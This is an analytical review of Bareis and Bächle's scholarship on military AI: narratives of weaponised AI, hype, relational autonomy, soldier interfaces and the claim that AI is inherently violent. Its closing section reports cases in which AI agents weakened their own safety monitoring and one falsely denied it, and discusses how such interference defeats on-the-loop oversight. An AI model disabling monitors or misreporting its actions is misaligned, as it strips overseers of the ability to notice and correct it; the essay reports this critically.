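Most respondents knew all four stories. Dominance was the most familiar, recognised by 395 of the 510 (77%), compared with 57% to 61% for each of the others. It also most often influenced people's thinking (35%), followed by uprising (25%). Only 5% said that none of the stories had influenced them, although *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence* (Bode, Huelss and colleagues, 2024) gives 9% for the same question.

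More than a quarter of respondents also named particular works themselves, mostly Indian films such as *Robot* (2010), in which a scientist builds an android to replace soldiers and a rival installs a chip that makes it murderous. A few mentioned the ancient epic *Mahabharata*. Bode and Mohan presume they were thinking of weapons such as the god Krishna's discus, which finds its target by itself and then returns to him.

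The results on policy are much weaker. 57% said popular culture had influenced their views on regulating such weapons. When then asked how, half said they didn't know, and another 15% gave invalid answers, some apparently written by AI. Bode and Mohan sensibly draw no firm conclusion.

Even the figures on familiarity need some care. YouGov aimed for a representative sample of Indian adults, but the questionnaire was in English, which only a minority of Indians read. Those who do are also the most likely to know English-language films. The description of "dominance" is close to simply saying that AI improves weapons, so someone could recognise it from the news without knowing any story.

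Bode and colleagues compare India with France, Japan and the United States, asking just over 500 people in each country the same questions. In Japan, 34% said that none of the four stories had influenced them. Across the four countries, and especially in the United States, respondents worried about people using AI maliciously and about machines malfunctioning, which are different fears from a robot rebellion. Bode and colleagues suggest that the Terminator image may have less influence than many assume, which is hard to reconcile with the introduction's confidence in that influence.

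Earlier Ipsos polling makes a simple link between frightening stories and opposition to autonomous weapons even less likely. In 2020, India was the only country surveyed where a majority, 56%, supported the weapons. The samples are different, but it seems that a public can know the story of the machine uprising well and still support autonomous weapons.

### Imagined dangers and real ones

None of this connects a story to a government's decision. The Indian government, for example, opposes a binding treaty and has argued that autonomy makes weapons more precise and avoids human error. It might hold that position whatever films its citizens had seen. To find a connection, researchers would need to talk to the people who make policy. For *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus*, Carpenter (2016) interviewed leading advocates in the campaign to ban the weapons and observed their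 events. Similar work with defence officials and engineers could establish which scenarios they used and what they would have done without those scenarios.

Second-order analysis also cannot measure how serious a danger is. A fear can come from a film and still be reasonable. Whether small drones could be used for mass murder, as in *Slaughterbots*, depends on their price, explosives and recognition software, and on the available defences. Bareis and Bächle may well be right that the drone swarm echoes Hitchcock's *The Birds*, but the resemblance has no bearing on any of these factors.

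Their reply is that legal and ethical work is good practice, and that they want to help it by exposing assumptions that lawyers and ethicists take for granted. The case of Lavender supports them. Lawyers who picture an autonomous weapon as a robot acting alone may overlook software that recommends people as targets and leaves the strike to someone else, and correcting that picture would improve the rules.

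But recognizing that the picture is wrong requires knowing how Lavender works, so the second-order approach depends on first-order knowledge. Some of the book's contributors supply that knowledge. Lucy Suchman, for instance, argues that autonomous weapons lack the situational awareness needed to tell civilians from combatants, as the laws of war require.

No published review of the book seems to take up these questions. Suchman was due to speak alongside both editors at a launch event in July 2025, according to the University of Bristol's *Book Launch* (2025). Bareis discussed the book a month later on the podcast New Books in Military History (2025).

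## AI hype, machine autonomy and the claim that AI is violent

Bächle often criticises the way people talk about AI, but Bareis wrote most of what the two have published on hype. In *The age of machine autonomy?* (2023), an essay for HIIG's blog, Bächle complains that people often replace the unclear label "AI" with the equally unclear "autonomous", and he doesn't use the word "hype". In their 2025 introduction, Bareis and Bächle call generative AI the latest round of AI-related hype, but for the concept they cite an article that Bareis wrote with two other colleagues.

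### Hype and ordinary guns

In *Technology hypes* (2023), Bareis, Roßmann and Bordignon describe hype as a rise and then a fall in attention to a technology and confidence in it. People who hype a technology urge others to act at once, before the opportunity passes. Imaginaries last longer and form the cultural background to such episodes. The word "hype" also implies the judgement that people are reacting inappropriately. Hype may lead to bad policy, wasted money, neglect of more pressing problems and a loss of trust in science.

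Autonomous weapons fit this description only partly, because diplomats have discussed them in Geneva since 2014 and attention has not collapsed. The sudden military interest in generative AI fits it better. But whether expectations are inflated depends on what the technology turns out to do, so nobody can tell from speeches and strategies alone.

Bareis and colleagues also cite Alfred Nordmann, who warned in his 2007 work on the ethics of nanotechnology that futuristic "tunnel visions" would draw attention and ethical effort away from more urgent matters. In their 2025 introduction, Bareis and Bächle make the same argument about weapons. They write that conventional firearms cause more suffering than AI-assisted military technology, but that "stupid" weapons lack the glamour that would make people care about them.

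They cite 48,830 gun deaths in the United States in 2021, 22,309 in Mexico in 2022 and 8,388 in South Africa in 2021. They also compare the global market for military AI, worth $7.4 billion in 2022, with the American firearm and ammunition industry, which accounted for $80.73 billion of economic activity.

Bareis probably wrote this passage, although Bächle is also a named author. In the dissertation's table of contributions, Bareis claims "Section 1, 2, 3 fully" for the introduction. If these sections are the introduction's numbered reflections, they include the comparison with guns, which is in the third.

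More than half of the American deaths were suicides, which have little to do with warfare. Bareis and Bächle also write that firearms killed more than 7,500 people in South Africa between October and December 2022. That would be nearly a year's toll of gun deaths, so it is probably a count of all murders, whatever the weapon. The money figures measure different things, since "total economic activity" is broader than the size of a market. A market figure may also understate how far military AI can spread because, as Bareis and Bächle point out, autonomous weapons are largely software, which people can download and which is hard to trace.

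Even an accurate count of present deaths would not measure future risk. Nuclear weapons have killed nobody in war since 1945, but few people would conclude that they deserve less attention than pistols. How much attention a weapon deserves depends on how much harm it might do, how likely that harm is, and how much anyone can still do about it. States give up weapons more easily before their armies depend on them, which is a reason to discuss autonomous weapons early.

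Bareis and Bächle also remark that the global use and trade of guns is "beyond any meaningful human control". This stretches the phrase, which campaigners use to ask whether a person decides on a particular attack. The gun trade is beyond control, but someone who fires a rifle usually does make that decision.

The argument would need evidence that the focus on autonomous weapons draws attention away from guns, and the introduction gives none. Bareis and colleagues also report an opposing view from Armin Grunwald, who argued in 2010 that public debate about imagined technologies can be worth the risk of tunnel vision because it lets society influence how they develop.

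The introduction's example of the war in Ukraine is better. Russia attacks with simple, mass-produced Shahed-136 drones, and Ukrainian forces attach grenades to civilian drones. These weapons are dangerous because they are cheap and numerous, and anyone who thinks only of intelligent machines could easily underestimate them. This comparison is also fairer, since both kinds of weapon are used in the same war.

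### Autonomy as a relation

Bächle's main contribution of his own concerns autonomy. In the 2023 essay, Bächle starts from a technical distinction, for which he refers to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None*:

- An automatic system reacts when something passes a simple threshold, as a pressure mine does.
- An automated system follows detailed rules that people wrote in advance.
- An autonomous system finds patterns in unfamiliar data and can adapt to situations that nobody planned for step by step.

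Bächle's scale classifies systems by their ability to learn, whereas the Pentagon's test is whether they can act without a person. The Phalanx gun would be automated on Bächle's scale because it follows fixed rules, even though it selects and engages targets by itself. Software that learns to recognise targets would count as autonomous even if it only recommended them. A regulator would need to know both whether a system can learn and whether it can act alone.

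Bächle thinks the word "autonomous" is useful because people recognise it at once and it lets engineers, philosophers, politicians and the public talk to each other. But they mean different things by it. Engineers mean roughly the third kind of system, while many philosophers mean free will and rational choice, which they regard as human. Arguments about whether machines are "really" autonomous therefore tend to make little progress. Bächle writes that machines are not autonomous in the philosophers' sense, but that it is questionable whether humans are either.

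That is why he calls the either-or understanding of autonomy "largely useless". Bächle instead sees autonomy as relational, something that people and machines produce together. People need language, a body, technology and social rules to act autonomously. Laws restrict what individuals may do and so protect each person's freedom from interference by others. Machines also depend on things outside themselves, such as energy and infrastructure, which is why he repeats the point by Bradshaw and colleagues that "autonomous system" is strictly a misnomer.

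This better explains the phrases humans "in", "on" or "out of" the loop. They describe what a person can do to the machine, and so refer to a relation between the two, even though they sound like grades of machine independence.

The relational view becomes less clear when Bächle applies it to humanoid robots. He calls humanoid robots with social features the most autonomous artificial agents at the time, because they can move through unfamiliar places and communicate with people by gesture and facial expression. But if autonomy belongs to the whole arrangement, it is odd to rank machines by how much of it they have. Counting possible relations doesn't clearly favour robots either, since a program with access to someone's email, bank account and company servers may be able to do far more than a humanoid robot.

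The relational view also leaves some questions about humans and machines open. After a strike, an investigator still has to find out whether a person chose the target and how much time that person had. Bächle is right that this doesn't require a theory of free will, but the investigator does have to distinguish what the person did from what the machine did.

Bareis and Bächle return to the idea in 2025 with the term "autonomy effects". They argue that autonomy emerges within social and material structures, and that researchers should study the mechanisms that produce it. GIS Arta, a system they describe without using that term, could serve as an example. Its Ukrainian developer called it "Uber for artillery". It combines information from drones, radars, satellites and observers with mobile phones to speed up artillery missions. No single part resembles a robot soldier, but together the parts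 do work that officers used to do. A rule that covers only self-contained machines could fail to cover such a network.

### From the weapon to the interface

If autonomy lies in relations, the place where person and machine meet becomes important. *The AI-Augmented Super Soldier* (Bächle, 2026), a chapter on soldiers whose abilities technology extends, examines this meeting point. Bächle describes responsibility, control and accountability as a "reassuring foundation" for debates about military AI, but argues that they often fit badly with how people and machines act together. He applies this argument to human agency (including unconscious decisions and the loss of skills), situational awareness and prediction.

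The chapter grew out of a talk at a conference in The Hague. In his abstract in the Asser Institute's *DILEMA 2023 Conference* (2023), Bächle writes that an interface determines how a system represents the world to a person's senses, how contact between the two begins and continues, and what the system can do to its surroundings. The term therefore covers more than screens and controls. His examples include exoskeletons, prostheses, augmented reality and the German army's "Infanterist der Zukunft" ("infantryman of the future"). He writes that superhuman abilities bring greater dependence.

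A soldier might wear a visor that outlines people in red when software classifies them as hostile. A human is still in the loop because the soldier pulls the trigger, but the software has already determined whom the soldier notices first. A soldier who has trained with the visor for years may also have become worse at judging without it. Bächle draws on N. Katherine Hayles's idea that cognition can be spread across people and devices and need not be conscious. On this view, the decision to shoot began before the soldier was aware of making it.

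The destruction of Iran Air Flight 655 shows both the strength and the limits of this approach. Christoph Ernst, who has given several talks with Bächle on military interfaces, has published an article on the case, according to the University of Bonn. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down the airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's system correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending, as an attacking plane might. People were in control throughout, so checking only whether humans were in the loop would not have revealed the problem. How the crew read and passed on the information mattered more. However, investigators could establish this only by separating the machine's data from the crew's reports. They might have missed the error if they had treated crew and computer as a single thinking system.

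A commander could also use distributed cognition as an excuse, by saying that the interface made the decision. But other people chose that interface and set the conditions for its use, so responsibility may move to them rather than disappear. Bächle's argument is most useful as a reason to look for those people.

### Is AI inherently violent?

The boldest claim in Bächle's recent work is that AI is inherently violent, which he and Bareis argue in a short essay for the website of the Institute of Art and Ideas. *AI isn't a dual-use technology, it is inherently violent* rejects the usual description of AI as "dual-use", meaning that it has both civilian and military uses. The essay most likely appeared in early 2026. The University of Bonn dates it to 30 March 2025, but that must be wrong, because the essay's introductory text refers to the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, and a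 reader commented on it on 6 March 2026.

Two of their reasons concern the design of AI. The first is that AI is universal, meaning that people can use the same technology for many purposes, not all of which can be predicted. A chatbot, for instance, can look up information, work as an assistant or stand in for a friend. This openness has also made AI attractive for war. The second is machine autonomy. AI allows violence to be divided into automated steps, such as identifying, tracking and engaging an enemy, that no longer need a person.

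The essay's opening argument is milder than its title. Bächle and Bareis refer there to "latent abilities" to inflict harm and a "particularly harmful and violent potential". They also acknowledge that AI can benefit medicine, research, industry and education. The phrase "inherently violent in design" comes from the introductory text, which an editor may have written.

The strong version, that AI is inherently violent, is hard to reconcile with their own view that technology and social processes shape each other. Their example is drones, since the same kind of aircraft can deliver medicine or explosives. If society helps to determine what a technology becomes, its violence cannot simply be built in. The milder version, that AI has a latent ability to inflict harm, avoids this problem, but it also applies to fertiliser and lorries.

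Universality is also a strange argument against the term "dual-use", because having many uses is close to what the term means. The same reasoning would make AI inherently medical. To show that violence is special among AI's uses, Bächle and Bareis would need an asymmetry, for example that AI makes attack easier than defence. The narrower claim that "dual-use" has become a poor category for regulators seems more defensible, because the category helps them only if some technologies fall outside it, and a general-purpose AI model almost never does.

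The dispute with Anthropic supports the same point. The company had tried to separate uses by contract, refusing to license its models for fully autonomous lethal weapons. The same models could be used for either purpose, and the two sides were fighting over who would decide which uses were allowed.

Bareis and colleagues mention "criti-hype", the historian Lee Vinsel's term for criticism that feeds on the hype it attacks. The essay's title comes close to criti-hype. In a headline, the claim that AI is violent by nature attracts attention in much the same way as the claim that AI will cure every disease, and both treat AI as one thing with a single character.

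The argument about automated steps is also in tension with Bächle and Bareis's earlier work. They now write that AI can go as far as "substituting human agency", but in 2022 and 2025 they described fully autonomous weapons as largely a conceptual possibility. Both statements can be true if "fully" means completely beyond human control, because a drone may find and attack a target by itself after people have built it, launched it and told it what to look for. But on the relational view nothing is ever fully autonomous, so we learn little about actual weapons from the earlier statement. A machine that identifies, tracks and engages a target without a person already meets the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon. A Ukrainian drone company confirmed in October 2023, before the 2025 book appeared, that such weapons were in use on the battlefield.

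"Substituting" is also an awkward word for Bächle because it brings back the contest between human and machine that he called useless in 2023. On a relational account, human agency moves from the person who pulls the trigger to those who choose the training data, define the targets and approve the mission. This account describes the automated steps more accurately and makes them easier to regulate.

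### Runaway AI as fiction and as a technical problem

In the 2025 introduction, Bareis and Bächle list AI that turns against its makers among the common tropes of stories about lost control. They add that the real opacity of AI systems encourages people to imagine networks taking on a life of their own. Later they call China's criterion of a weapon that nobody can stop an "absurd" scenario of AI gone rogue. Going by the dissertation's account of who wrote what, Bareis probably wrote the passage on tropes but does not claim the section containing the word "absurd".

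More recent events cast doubt on that word. In October 2026, ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* that OpenAI had described two recent cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said that this might be "benign" over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

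These cases show that a system can interfere with the means people use to supervise it without being told to. They do not show a machine that cannot be stopped. OpenAI noticed what its agents had done, and the agents were not weapons. Taking routine instructions too far is a long way from hating humanity or planning to rule it, so the cases give little support to the film version of the story. But loss of control can be partial and temporary, and a few minutes could be enough for a weapon to kill someone.

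Bächle's theory fits these cases better than the label "trope" does. A person "on the loop" can intervene only after noticing that something is wrong, and usually learns this from the system's own displays and records. If the system can switch off a monitor or misreport its actions, the person still has the authority to stop it but may see no reason to. Engineers would therefore have to test whether a weapon's operators notice such interference in time, as well as whether the stop button works.
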